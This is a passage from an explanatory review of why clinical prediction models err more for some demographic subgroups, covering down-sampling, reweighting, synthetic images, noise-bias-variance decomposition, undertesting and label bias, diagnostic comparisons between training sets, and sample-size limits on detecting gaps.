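The training subset in the second row was probably balanced by diagnosis rather than by demographic subgroup. One passage calls it demographically balanced, but the list of training sets and the results section both call it class-balanced. "Class" here means diagnosis, so the team apparently evened out the numbers of slices with and without COVID-19. The small gain for the worst subgroup and the larger loss on average are therefore weak evidence about the effect of discarding men or older patients.

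The synthetic images were balanced by sex, age and diagnosis, so it is also unclear which kind of balance helped. When the synthetic images had the same mix as the real data, training on them first gave lower scores than training on all the real slices alone.

The result with 585 real slices also depended on another 62,829 real slices used to train the generator, so it is not the hundredfold saving in data that it appears to be. Ibrahim and colleagues did not report results for a classifier trained directly on all of these real slices. The paper's description also suggests that they tested the classifiers on slices used to train the generator. If so, the synthetic images could have given the classifiers information about the test patients, which would make the scores too high.

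Evidence from chest X-rays is mixed on whether synthetic images narrow the gaps between subgroups. Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported better classification and smaller demographic disparities in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, models trained first on synthetic images had a higher AUROC in seven of eight subgroups by sex and race in one dataset and in all eight in another. But in the first dataset, the gap between the best and worst subgroups changed little on average.

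### Which option suits which model?

The choice of method depends on how closely the model fits its training data, how many minority patients there are, and whether clinicians may use a patient's subgroup to make a prediction. Reweighting, over-sampling and down-sampling require the subgroup only during training. Separate and fine-tuned models also require it for each new patient, which is a problem if the patient's race is missing from the record or the hospital does not allow predictions to depend on it.

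| Option | Where it suits best | Main risk | Subgroup needed for new patients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Logistic regression and other models that don't fit every patient exactly | Large weights make a few patients very influential | No |
| Over-sampling | The same models, when the software doesn't accept weights | A flexible model memorises the repeated patients | No |
| Down-sampling | Very flexible models, with many minority patients and different patterns in the subgroups | Less data for everyone | No |
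| Separate models | A large minority whose pattern differs greatly from the majority's | Too few cases in the smaller subgroup | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Neural networks, with too few minority patients for a separate model | Too much fine-tuning fits the peculiarities of those few patients | Yes |
| Synthetic data | Images, with a generator tested on the minority | The classifier learns the generator's mistakes | No, unless developers build a model for each subgroup |

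For a typical hospital model with a few dozen predictors, reweighting is the natural first choice. Developers can try several weights, from the minority subgroup's natural share of the data up to one half, without discarding any patients. But if the minority has only a few dozen cases, predictions for it will be uncertain at any weight, and the test data may contain too few cases to show which weight was best.

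## What can cause an error gap besides too few minority patients?

An error gap can also arise because the records predict outcomes less well in one subgroup, because the model's form suits one subgroup better, or because clinicians missed more of one subgroup's diagnoses. Down-sampling can sometimes reduce the harm from an ill-suited model, but it can't add missing information to the records or correct a missed diagnosis.

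### Noise, bias and variance

Chen and colleagues split each subgroup's expected error into three parts:

expected error = noise + bias + variance

- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the recorded characteristics. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, for example because nobody recorded how frail they were.
- Bias, as in the hospital example, is extra error that stays the same whichever patients the developer happens to train the model on.
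- Variance is extra error from predictions that change from one training set to the next, often because the model has too few patients to learn from.

The error gap is the sum of the differences between the subgroups in each part. Chen and colleagues prove this for the false negative rate (FNR), the false positive rate (FPR), the overall share of wrong predictions and the squared error. (With yes-or-no predictions, variance can lower the error for some patients. If the model usually gets a patient wrong, an unusual training set may get that patient right.)

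More patients reduce variance, and a more flexible model reduces bias, but only more informative measurements reduce noise. Suppose that 20% of patients with identical records die. If missed deaths and false alarms count equally, the best prediction is that they all survive, which is wrong for 20% of them no matter how many patients the hospital adds to the training data. Suppose a new blood test then shows that a fifth of them have an 80% risk of death and the rest have a 5% risk. Predicting death only for the high-risk fifth is wrong for 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 5% = 8% of these patients.

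The same measurement can be much more informative in one subgroup than in another. In *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), which uses data on workers in several US states, adding education as a predictor reduced error about three times as much for women as for men in one comparison. Using more characteristics narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

Resampling can't close an error gap caused by a difference in noise without adding error elsewhere. If noise is 14% in the minority and 10% in the majority, no model that uses the same characteristics can get the minority's error below 14%. The errors can be equal only if the majority's rises to at least 14%, of which at least four percentage points would be avoidable. Equalising only the false negative rates, by lowering the minority's threshold, also adds bias in this framework, because it departs from the best decision rule.

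### Variance depends on more than subgroup size

*A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calculates how uncertain individual predictions of acute kidney injury would be in a model built from 795 intensive-care patients. The 95% uncertainty interval around a patient's predicted risk would be, on average, 13 percentage points wide for White patients, 24 for Black patients and 35 for Asian patients.

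In their formula for logistic regression, discarding majority patients can never narrow the minority's intervals if the model has the correct form.

The larger subgroup can also have the higher variance. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) measured variance by training 101 models on resampled versions of the same data and counting how often the models disagreed about each person. In a well-known dataset for predicting income, about two-thirds of the people are men, yet the models disagreed more often about men, probably because more men earned close to the income cutoff. Down-sampling the men to match the number of women would probably have made the predictions for men even less stable.

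### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training data grow. Chen and colleagues describe each subgroup's curve with the formula

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where *n* is the number of training patients from that subgroup and δ is the floor that remains with unlimited data. This is Rolf and colleagues' scaling law without the part that any patient can reduce, so one subgroup's patients can't improve predictions for another.

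Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5 in both subgroups, and the floor is 0.14 for the minority and 0.10 for the majority.

| Training patients | Minority's error | Majority's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 minority, 9,000 majority | 0.172 | 0.111 | 0.061 |
| 1,000 minority, 1,000 majority | 0.172 | 0.132 | 0.040 |
| 9,000 minority, 9,000 majority | 0.151 | 0.111 | 0.040 |
| Unlimited numbers of both | 0.140 | 0.100 | 0.040 |

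About two-thirds of the original gap comes from the error floors and would persist with unlimited data. Down-sampling the majority removes the other third without improving predictions for any minority patients. In a clinic with the original mix of patients, down-sampling would add about 190 wrong predictions per 10,000 patients, all for majority patients. Collecting data from 8,000 more minority patients would narrow the gap by the same amount by improving predictions for the minority.

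If α and β also differ between subgroups, the gap can widen or reverse as the sample size increases. Chen and colleagues show that two such curves can cross up to twice, so a gap measured at one sample size may poorly predict the gap at another.

### Deaths in intensive care

Chen and colleagues applied these ideas to 25,879 adults in intensive care at a Boston hospital. They predicted death in hospital from clinicians' notes from the first 48 hours, using logistic regression on the 10,000 most frequent words. The model did not use ethnicity as an input, and its AUROC was 0.81.

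They also used software to sort the vocabulary of the notes into 50 topics, then compared error rates among patients whose notes dealt with each topic. The last two rows of the table show topics with especially large differences.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 583 | 2,327 | 832 | 3,761 | 18,377 |
| Died in hospital | 14.2% | 10.9% | 10.3% | 18.4% | 13.4% |
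| Wrong predictions, cancer | 21.6% | 25.4% | 12.3% | 30.2% | 18.5% |
| Wrong predictions, heart and arteries | 5.4% | 5.3% | 3.8% | 20.4% | 10.0% |

Having too few patients does not explain the differences in error between groups. Hispanic patients made up only 3% of the data but had the lowest overall loss, which is the average probability that the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. White patients, who made up 71%, had a higher loss. As the training set grew, loss fell in every group and some of the differences between groups shrank, but the improvement appeared to level off. For cancer patients, Chen and colleagues estimated that more training data would not reduce the error, and they recommended adding laboratory results and a more detailed medical history instead.

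Differences in death rates probably account for much of the overall gap. Hispanic patients had the lowest loss and the lowest death rate, and "Other" patients had the highest of both. A model that predicted the group's death rate for every patient would have a loss of 0.18 for Hispanic patients and 0.30 for "Other" patients. This decomposition counts such a difference as unequal noise, but it doesn't mean that the notes were less informative for one group. The FNRs varied much less, with overlapping confidence intervals for every group except Asian patients. Death rates can't explain the whole gap, because Black and Hispanic patients had similar death rates but very different losses.

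The differences among cancer patients are uncertain. A test set with a fifth of the patients would include about 166 Hispanic patients, of whom about 17 died, and only some of the 166 had cancer. Chen and colleagues also picked the topics with the largest differences from 50 candidates, so chance has probably exaggerated those differences.

This study also casts doubt on the assumption that training on one subgroup's data doesn't improve a model's predictions for another. In preliminary tests, training a separate model for each group raised the error rates, which Chen and colleagues attributed to the smaller training sets.

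### Why the floor is hard to estimate

The floor δ combines noise with any bias that remains when data are unlimited, so even measuring it perfectly would not reveal the cause of a gap. If the minority's floor is high, the hospital might need a new blood test to reduce noise, or only a more flexible model to reduce bias. Comparing two models can help, since noise is the same for both. If the more flexible model has a smaller gap and differences in variance don't explain the change, the simpler model's bias must have contributed to its gap.

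Estimating noise directly is difficult when patients have many recorded characteristics. Chen and colleagues tried three standard methods on the income data. For men, the first gave an upper limit of 29%, the second an upper limit of 4%, and the third a range of 10% to 19%, which contradicts the second.

Extrapolating a learning curve can also give implausible answers. Chen and colleagues predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, with an average squared error of 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women. The fitted floors were 0.0011 and 0.0013, which suggested that more data would eliminate the gap. But they also imply that a model with enough data could predict ratings almost perfectly from review text, which is hard to believe.

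The same analysis included something close to a test of down-sampling. Chen and colleagues fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939, far fewer than they had, and gradually added reviews of women's books until the numbers were equal. According to the paper's text, the error for women's books fell well below the best result from the full data, but according to the chart's caption, it was higher. They had also switched from a random forest to linear regression, so the result is weak evidence that discarding reviews of men's books helped.

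Some learning curves don't follow the formula. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured curves for 24 algorithms on 72 carefully chosen datasets. In about 14% of the curves, the error rose at some point as the data grew, or the improvements did not steadily diminish. The share was 5% for logistic regression, 3% for random forests and 28% for a basic neural network. The fitted formula's typical error was more than ten times as large on curves that broke the pattern as on those that followed it. All the curves cover whole datasets, and curves for a small subgroup would be even less certain because they rely on fewer test patients.

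### Newer ways to attribute a gap

Recent methods compare subgroups after adjusting for specific differences between them. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) reweight the whole test population to resemble one subgroup, then compare the model's performance in that subgroup and in the reweighted population.

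Suppose a model is wrong for 5% of patients with mild illness and 25% of patients with severe illness, regardless of subgroup. If 20% of the whole population and 50% of the minority are severely ill, the error rate is 9% overall and 15% in the minority. Reweighting the population so that half of it is severely ill raises its error rate to 15%, the same as the minority's. The gap therefore comes from the minority's higher share of severely ill patients.

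When the team tested the method on US census data, differences in recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for income predictions than for predictions of enrolment in public health insurance. For insurance, knowing a person's group improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that people with similar records but from different groups had different chances of being enrolled.

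The method can't show whether a gap comes from too little data. In the example above, the model might be wrong for 25% of severely ill patients because their outcomes are unpredictable, or because it saw too few severely ill patients in training. The reweighted comparison would look the same in both cases. Pfohl and colleagues list separating these causes as future work.

Other recent methods have related uses:

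- *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests which subgroups lose accuracy when a model moves to new data. It then tests whether changes in patients' characteristics or in their risks explain the loss.
- *ShapShift* (2026) explains why a model's predictions change between datasets, but not why its errors do.
- *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) separates the effect of different outcome rates from other differences between subgroups. In a small public sample of intensive-care records, outcome rates seemed to have a dramatic effect, but much of it was due to the sample's size. The effect was far smaller in the full data.

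*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses software to find groups of patients for whom a model performs unusually well or badly, an approach similar to Chen and colleagues' search through topics. For a model that detects an enlarged heart, gaps were larger across these groups than across the usual demographic ones, with accuracy ranging from 61% to 92%. The share of cases caught differed significantly in 6 of 17 groups, but the AUROC did in only one. Most of the gaps may therefore depend more on outcome rates and the decision threshold than on how well the model ranks patients.

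### Untested patients and missed diagnoses

All these methods rely on records that correctly show who had the outcome. But developers often define an outcome by a test result and count every untested patient as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, use "disparate censorship" for any difference in testing rates between subgroups, and "undertesting" for when patients in one subgroup are tested less often than patients with the same risk in another.

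In a hypothetical example, 100 patients in each subgroup have a disease. Clinicians test 80 of them in the majority and 60 in the minority, and the test is always right. In both subgroups, the model flags 90% of the tested cases and 25% of the untested ones, which tend to have less obvious symptoms.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Tested cases: flagged / missed | 72 / 8 | 54 / 6 |
| Untested cases: flagged / missed | 5 / 15 | 10 / 30 |
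| FNR according to the records | 10% | 10% |
| True FNR | 23% | 36% |

The recorded gap is zero, but the true gap is 13 percentage points. The ten untested minority patients whom the model correctly flagged also count as false alarms in the records. Discarding majority patients at random would correct neither error, because it doesn't change either subgroup's testing rate.

Undertesting does not always make a model rank patients less accurately in one subgroup than in the other. Chang and colleagues studied this mathematically and in simulations with equal numbers of patients in each subgroup, so a shortage of minority patients could not explain any gap.

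| Difference between the subgroups | Effect of undertesting on ranking |
|---|---|
| None | No gap |
| Characteristics differ, but patients with the same characteristics have the same risk | A gap arises if clinicians undertest the higher-risk subgroup and miss cases |
| Patients with the same characteristics have different risks | A gap can arise if the signs that prompt a test don't match the signs of the disease in each subgroup |

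When clinicians undertested the lower-risk subgroup, the gap in AUROC stayed at or below 0.01, even when they missed nearly all of that subgroup's cases. However, AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, and missing cases in the training data also lower the predicted risks.

Testing rates do differ between groups in practice, but the differences are modest among similar patients. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, matched emergency visits by Black and White patients on age, sex, main complaint and urgency. At the study's Boston hospital, matching reduced the difference in blood count testing from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7.

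| Share of matched visits with the test, Boston | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin, a marker of heart damage | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The differences in testing at a Michigan hospital were similar. The team could not determine why clinicians ordered each test, so the study doesn't show whether they tested Black patients too little or White patients too much. The team also could not measure how much the differences would affect a model's errors, because they did not know which patients were truly ill.

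Which group is tested more also depends on the test. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) studied 15,601 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. After adjustment for other differences, Black patients had 19% higher odds than White patients of a lactate test on the first day, while women had about 6% fewer repeat tests than men. A developer therefore has to check for differences between groups in the use of the test that defines the outcome.

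### How wrong labels spread

How missed diagnoses in one subgroup affect a model's predictions depends partly on whether the model can tell the subgroups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers deliberately mislabelled some ill patients in one subgroup as healthy, then tested the models on correct labels. When a patient's subgroup was hard to identify from the images, the models did not get significantly worse, because they could learn the correct pattern from the other subgroup. When it was easy to identify, performance fell mainly in the underdiagnosed subgroup.

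In a mammography experiment, *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) found that wrong labels in an easily recognised subgroup mainly affected that subgroup if it was the minority, but affected everyone if it was the majority. Down-sampling might help when the wrong labels are in the majority, since it would give the minority's correct labels more influence. If they are in the minority, it could make things worse by discarding correctly labelled majority patients.

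Wrong labels in the test data can also exaggerate a gap. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) examined models that outline structures in medical images. The models performed worse on younger patients, and the gap was 0.056 when measured against lower-quality labels but 0.040 against the best available labels. Training on the lower-quality labels increased the bias, even though the training data were balanced by age.

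Some training methods try to correct for missing tests. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) estimate the outcomes of untested patients instead of assuming that these patients are healthy. In simulated data and a sepsis task, this reduced the differences between subgroups without lowering the AUROC. A hospital could check such estimates by testing a random sample of the patients whom clinicians would normally leave untested. This would also give it a less biased measure of each subgroup's FNR.

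## Which comparisons separate sample size from pattern differences in a given dataset?

A team can distinguish a sample-size effect from a pattern difference by training the same kind of model on several subsets of its data and testing them all on the same patients. The most direct comparison trains one model on minority patients and another on an equal number of majority patients, then tests both on minority patients. If the majority-trained model does just as well, the subgroups probably follow much the same pattern. The main limitation is usually the test set, which may include too few minority patients with the outcome to reveal a difference.

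### The training sets

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 training patients, 1,000 of them from the minority, and a separate set of test patients in their natural proportions.

| Training set | Majority | Minority | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 9,000 | 1,000 | Starting point |
| Same-total control | 1,800 | 200 | Loses 8,000 patients but keeps the proportions |
| Down-sampled | 1,000 | 1,000 | Loses 8,000 patients and changes the proportions |
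| Minority only | 0 | 1,000 | Removes the majority's influence |
| Majority only, cut | 1,000 | 0 | Allows comparisons at equal size, tested on each subgroup |
| All data, with interactions | 9,000 | 1,000 | Lets each predictor's effect differ by subgroup |

The same-total control is a random sample of all patients, the same size as the down-sampled set. Comparing a model trained on this control with one trained on the full data shows the effect of having fewer patients, and comparing it with the down-sampled model shows the effect of changing the subgroup proportions. The surgical study in St Louis had no such control, but one would have contained about 16,250 White and 4,160 Black patients. To justify down-sampling, the down-sampled model has to outperform the model trained on all the data as well as the control, because the control has lost most of its minority patients.

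A few details can spoil these comparisons:

- The team should choose settings such as the penalty on large weights separately for each training set. A setting that suits 10,000 patients may be wrong for 1,000.
- Equal numbers of patients can include unequal numbers of cases. In St Louis, the down-sampled data had about 70 more White deaths than Black deaths. Cutting the White patients to about 8,100 would equalise the deaths instead, and it is worth running both versions.
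- Because different outcome rates shift the predicted risks, the team should compare AUROCs, or false negative rates (FNRs) at the same false positive rate (FPR).

### What each explanation predicts

The next table applies the linear regression formula given earlier to three hypothetical hospitals with these patient numbers and 100 predictors. Each hospital starts with a squared error of about 1.11 for the minority and 1.01 for the majority, but for a different reason:

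- **Too few minority patients:** The model fits separate weights for each subgroup, although the true weights are the same.
- **Different patterns:** The model fits one set of weights, but the true weights differ (D² = 0.125).
- **Noisier outcomes:** The model fits one set of weights and the patterns are the same, but the noise variance is 1.1 in the minority and 1 in the majority.

Each cell gives the minority's error, then the majority's.

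| Training set | Too few minority patients | Different patterns | Noisier outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 1.111 / 1.011 | 1.111 / 1.011 | 1.110 / 1.010 |
| Same-total control | 2.000 / 1.059 | 1.154 / 1.054 | 1.153 / 1.053 |
| Down-sampled | 1.111 / 1.111 | 1.086 / 1.086 | 1.155 / 1.055 |
| Minority only | 1.111 / – | 1.111 / – | 1.222 / – |
| Majority only, cut | 1.111 / 1.111 | 1.236 / 1.111 | 1.211 / 1.111 |
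| All data, with penalised interactions | 1.010 / 1.010 | 1.061 / 1.011 | 1.110 / 1.010 |

The first hospital's model has to fit separate weights, because a sample-size gap requires something that the model can learn only from minority patients.

Comparing the minority-only model with the down-sampled majority-only model on minority patients shows whether it matters which subgroup the training patients come from. Both models were trained on 1,000 patients, so sample size can't explain a difference in their errors. In the hospital where the subgroups' patterns differ, the minority-only model's error is 1.111 and the majority-only model's is 1.236. In the other two hospitals, the errors are nearly equal.

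The allocation experiments by Alloula and colleagues include a similar comparison, between a subgroup making up none of the final training data and all of it. In their chest X-ray data, patients with support devices made up less than a fifth of the original data, yet predictions for them did not improve as their share rose. The starting models had already been trained on every subgroup, so these experiments may understate the differences.

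**Does the minority-only model have lower error than the pooled one?** If the minority-only model has lower error despite training on a tenth of the patients, that is strong evidence of a pattern difference. If it doesn't, the patterns may still differ. In the table, both models have an error of 1.111 because the bias that separate training removes happens to equal the variance it adds. If D² were twice as large, the pooled model's error would be 1.213, and the minority-only model would be clearly better.

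**Are the errors equal at equal size?** This comparison tests each single-subgroup model on its own subgroup, with both models trained on the same number of patients. If both errors are 1.111, the subgroups are equally predictable, so the original gap came from their unequal numbers. Either the model had too few minority patients to learn from, or the majority dominated the shared weights. The test on minority patients above shows which. If a gap remains, as with errors of 1.222 and 1.111, the likely causes are noise or missing variables, and changing the subgroup proportions won't remove the gap.

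Where the patterns differ, down-sampling slightly lowers the minority's error, because losing 8,000 patients adds about 0.04 and the new subgroup proportions subtract about 0.07. Where the minority's outcomes are noisier, the new proportions make almost no difference. Where there are too few minority patients, down-sampling closes the gap entirely by raising the majority's error.

The results in the last row assume that the model's penalty pulls the subgroups' weights together by the best possible amount, which a real team would have to estimate. In the hospital with different patterns, this model predicts better than the down-sampled one for both subgroups. *Maximizing Predictive Performance for Small Subgroups* (2024) proposes a model of this kind for healthcare, with interactions between group and every predictor, weights based on group size, and a separate penalty for each group. Discarding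 patients may therefore not be the best response, even if the protocol shows a pattern difference.

### How the readings can mislead

Several causes can act at once, so the team has to read each comparison separately. Suppose the minority has both a different pattern (D² = 0.125) and noisier outcomes (1.1). The pooled model's error for the minority is then 1.212 and the minority-only model's is 1.222, which on its own suggests that the patterns are the same. But the cut majority-only model's error for the minority is 1.336, which shows the pattern difference. The single-subgroup models' errors still differ at equal size, which shows the difference in noise.

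An automated diagnostic that always returns a single verdict can fail without warning. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used synthetic patients to test a diagnostic that attributes a gap to misleading predictors, wrongly recorded outcomes or neither. It classified all 144 cases correctly when its assumptions held. When the researchers gave it the wrong list of suspect predictors, it missed all 48 cases in which misleading predictors had caused the gap, and its output gave no sign of a problem.

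A classifier that is too rigid can produce what looks like a pattern difference, as in the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a risk that rises only after age 60. If the majority patients are all under 60 and the minority patients are all over 60, the minority-only model performs much better, even though age affects risk in the same way in both subgroups.

Repeating the comparison with a more flexible model would expose this mistake if the majority included some patients over 60. If it includes none, even a flexible model can't learn the rise from majority patients. The hospital then needs data from older patients, who could be from either subgroup.

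A model with too many weights for its data has the opposite problem. With 200 minority patients instead of 1,000, the minority-only model's error would be 2.0. The majority-only model would still do worse by 0.125 on average, but variation between draws could easily hide that difference.

### Bacterial vaginosis in four ethnic groups

Celeste, Ming and colleagues (2023) ran part of this protocol in *Ethnic disparity in diagnosing asymptomatic bacterial vaginosis using machine learning*. Bacterial vaginosis (BV) is an imbalance of the vaginal bacteria that raises the risk of infections and premature birth. They predicted BV in 394 women without symptoms from the mix of bacteria in a vaginal sample and the sample's acidity. The models did not use ethnicity as an input.

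The team trained four algorithms on data from all the women, then trained the best one, a support vector machine, on each ethnic group separately. Average precision summarises, across all thresholds, the share of flagged women who have bacterial vaginosis (BV).

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 96 | 104 | 97 | 97 |
| Women with BV | 13 | 42 | 32 | 10 |
| Balanced accuracy, four pooled models | 65–87% | 91–94% | 87–89% | 90–98% |
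| Balanced accuracy after training on own group | Fell | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Average precision after training on own group | Fell | Rose | Fell | Rose |

Training on one group left the ranking unchanged, with the best results for white women, followed by Black, Hispanic and Asian women.

The number of women in each group can't explain these gaps, because down-sampling every group to the size of the smallest would have removed only ten women. The number of cases is a poor explanation too, since white women had the fewest cases and the best results. The gaps also persisted between separate models of nearly equal size, which points to noise, missing variables or an unsuitable model. Celeste and colleagues suggest that the bacteria are part of the reason. Asian women were spread most evenly across the recognised types of bacterial community, and no single microbe clearly separated those with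 BV from those without.

The reason training on one group lowered balanced accuracy is harder to determine. With five-fold cross-validation, the pooled model trained on about 315 women and each single-group model on about 80. Celeste and colleagues attribute the decline to the smaller samples, which is plausible, but they did not train a model on 80 women drawn from all four groups. If that model had done even worse for Black women than the model trained only on Black women, it would mean that their pattern probably differs from the other groups'.

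The rise in average precision for Black and white women suggests such a difference, because models trained on a quarter of the data ranked these women better. Average precision can rise while balanced accuracy falls if the ranking improves but the threshold becomes less suitable. Only 10% of the white women had BV, compared with 25% of the whole sample, so a model trained on white women alone may flag too few of them.

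Other results suggest that the groups have much in common. When the team selected predictors using data from Black women, balanced accuracy for Asian women was 88.9%, higher than with all the predictors or with those selected using Asian women's own data. Black women had over three times as many cases as Asian women, which probably made the relevant bacteria easier to identify. With predictors selected using data from Hispanic women, Asian women had some of their lowest balanced accuracies but their best average precision, so these results are unstable.

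The dataset has only 13 Asian women with BV, so a handful of women could account for the ranking. The support vector machine's balanced accuracy was 96.6% for white women and at most 86.6% for Asian women. If the FPRs were equal, that ten-point difference would amount to two or three more missed cases among those 13. The team averaged 50 test results from ten repeats of five-fold cross-validation, but all of them reuse the same 13 women.

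### Matching and latent separation as supporting checks

If the gap between subgroups disappears when test patients are matched on covariates (their recorded characteristics), as in the surgical study, differences in those characteristics probably caused it. If the gap remains, the cause could be a pattern difference, a missing variable or wrongly recorded outcomes. Matching can't rule out a sample-size effect, because the model may have had few patients like the matched ones to learn from in either subgroup.

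Choosing matching variables also requires judgment. When Tripathi and colleagues matched men and women, they left out ideal body weight because it depends directly on sex, but kept height because it might matter for other calculations.

For a neural network, the team can also check latent separation, the distance between the subgroups in the model's internal representation. This requires only one trained prediction model. A simple way to check is to train a second classifier to predict a patient's subgroup from the representation, separately for patients with and without the outcome. If its predictions are no better than chance in both groups, changing the subgroup's share of the training data is unlikely to help. If they are good, the share may matter, and the training comparisons are worth running.

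### Is the gap larger than chance would produce?

If the St Louis team had set aside a fifth of its patients for testing, the test set would have contained about 55 Black and 271 White patients who died. Suppose the model's true FNR is 30% in both subgroups. The 95% margin of error for the gap is then

1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/55 + 0.3 × 0.7/271) = 0.13

or 13 percentage points either way. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 55 Black patients. Even with unlimited White deaths, a margin of five points would require about 320 Black deaths. At a death rate of 2.7%, that means about 12,000 Black test patients, more than the entire dataset contains.

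A gap that is not statistically significant is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment by the model. Roy and colleagues calculate the smallest gap that a test would detect 80% of the time:

minimum detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here *p* is the assumed error rate and *n* is the number of cases in the smaller subgroup. With 55 cases and an error rate of 30%, the minimum detectable gap is 24 points, or about 19 after allowing for the larger number of White deaths. In the synthetic data, the gap by age averaged 11 points and was not significant for any of 16 diseases, but the minimum detectable gap was 33 points.

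*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) describes how a very small subgroup provides too little data to reject either the assumption that a model is fair or the assumption that it is unfair. In the St Louis example, an observed gap of 5 points would be compatible with anything from an 8-point advantage for Black patients to an 18-point disadvantage.

Tripathi and colleagues reported intervals instead of significance tests because they judged the importance of a difference by its size, regardless of how certain it was.

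Some subgroup results are too sparse to interpret. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn’s disease* reports a subgroup of 21 patients, only one of whom did not respond to the drug. The AUROC was 1.000 because that patient had the highest predicted risk, which would happen by chance one time in 21. But the model did not flag the patient, so the FNR was 100%.

The usual formula for a confidence interval is also unreliable with so few cases. If a model caught all ten of the white women with BV, the formula would give an FNR of 0% with no uncertainty. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to 28%. *Predictive frameworks for youth basketball* uses the Wilson interval for subgroup results because it is more reliable with few events.

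### Paired comparisons and repeated draws

Comparing two training sets is easier than comparing two subgroups, because both models can be tested on the same patients. Suppose the model trained on all the data misses 17 of the 55 Black patients who died, and the down-sampled model misses 14. If the models had been tested on different patients, the margin of error for this 5.5-point improvement would be about 17 points. But suppose they were tested on the same patients and disagreed about only five, with the down-sampled model catching four that the other missed and missing one that the other caught. The remaining 50 patients don't affect the difference, so the margin falls to about 8 points, though the improvement could still be due to chance.

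Averaging over repeated draws reduces the uncertainty from the random choice of majority patients. If the FNR has a standard deviation of three points from one draw to the next, averaging 20 draws reduces this uncertainty to about 0.7 points. The uncertainty from having few test patients remains. To account for both sources, the team can resample the test patients while keeping each patient's predictions from all the models together.

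The average over draws can also hide how often a method fails. Roy and colleagues recalibrated the model separately for each group in 48 runs on their synthetic data. The error gap shrank in 19 runs, grew in 28 and stayed the same in one, and the average change was close to zero. Because a hospital will use one model from one run, the team should report how often down-sampling lowered the minority's error, as well as the average change.

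### Calibration gaps caused by unequal test groups

Some calibration measures come out worse for a smaller group even when the model is equally well calibrated for everyone. The expected calibration error sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and averages the distance between predicted and observed risk across bins. Chance makes the observed risk too high in some bins and too low in others, but every distance counts as positive, so these deviations don't cancel. If the true and predicted risks are both 10%, the average distance is about 5 percentage points in a bin of 20 patients and 1.2 points in a bin of 400.

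Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis*, studied a model that recognises malignant skin lesions, using a Brazilian dataset with about 20 times as many images of light skin as of dark skin. The model separated malignant from benign lesions about equally well in both groups, but calibration looked worse for dark skin on several measures. When the team randomly removed light-skin test images until the two groups were the same size, the calibration differences disappeared.

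Differences can also lose significance because a smaller test set makes every estimate less certain. To test the effect of sample size, Ricci Lara and colleagues simulated a million cases with known risks. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected calibration error was significantly higher with a tenth of the test cases than with all of them. The effect was less noticeable for badly calibrated models, so it matters most for models that developers have already recalibrated.

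Down-sampling the majority only to measure calibration makes sense because the model still trains on everyone. If the minority has too few test patients even for that, Ricci Lara and colleagues recommend measuring how much the Brier score or log loss improves after recalibration, since group size affects these measures much less.

### How many patients does a subgroup need?

Current guidance asks developers to evaluate subgroups, but the best-known sample-size rules are for a validation study as a whole. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. They prefer a calculation tailored to the model. For a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, this calculation gave 949 patients, 408 with the outcome,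 whereas the rule of 100 would have given 233.

A team could apply these rules to each subgroup. In St Louis, the test set would need about 3,700 Black patients, more than a third of those available, to include 100 deaths among them. Even then, an FNR of 30% for Black patients would have a margin of error of nine percentage points, and the margin for the difference between their FNR and another subgroup's would be wider.

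Another weakness of the standard calculations is that they treat the model's expected performance as a known number. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that allows for uncertainty about that performance. The uncertainty is likely to be greatest for a small subgroup, because earlier studies also had few patients from it.

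Training data can fall short in the same way. For the kidney injury model discussed earlier, a standard calculation gives a minimum sample size of 511 patients, but Riley and colleagues note that a random sample of that size would include only about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients. In a follow-up paper on outcomes that develop over time, they applied the same check to 920 women with breast cancer. They expected a larger average error in predicted risk for premenopausal women (3.2 percentage points) than for postmenopausal women (2.7), mainly because only 26% of the women were premenopausal. They connect these checks to TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models that recommends examining performance in subgroups.

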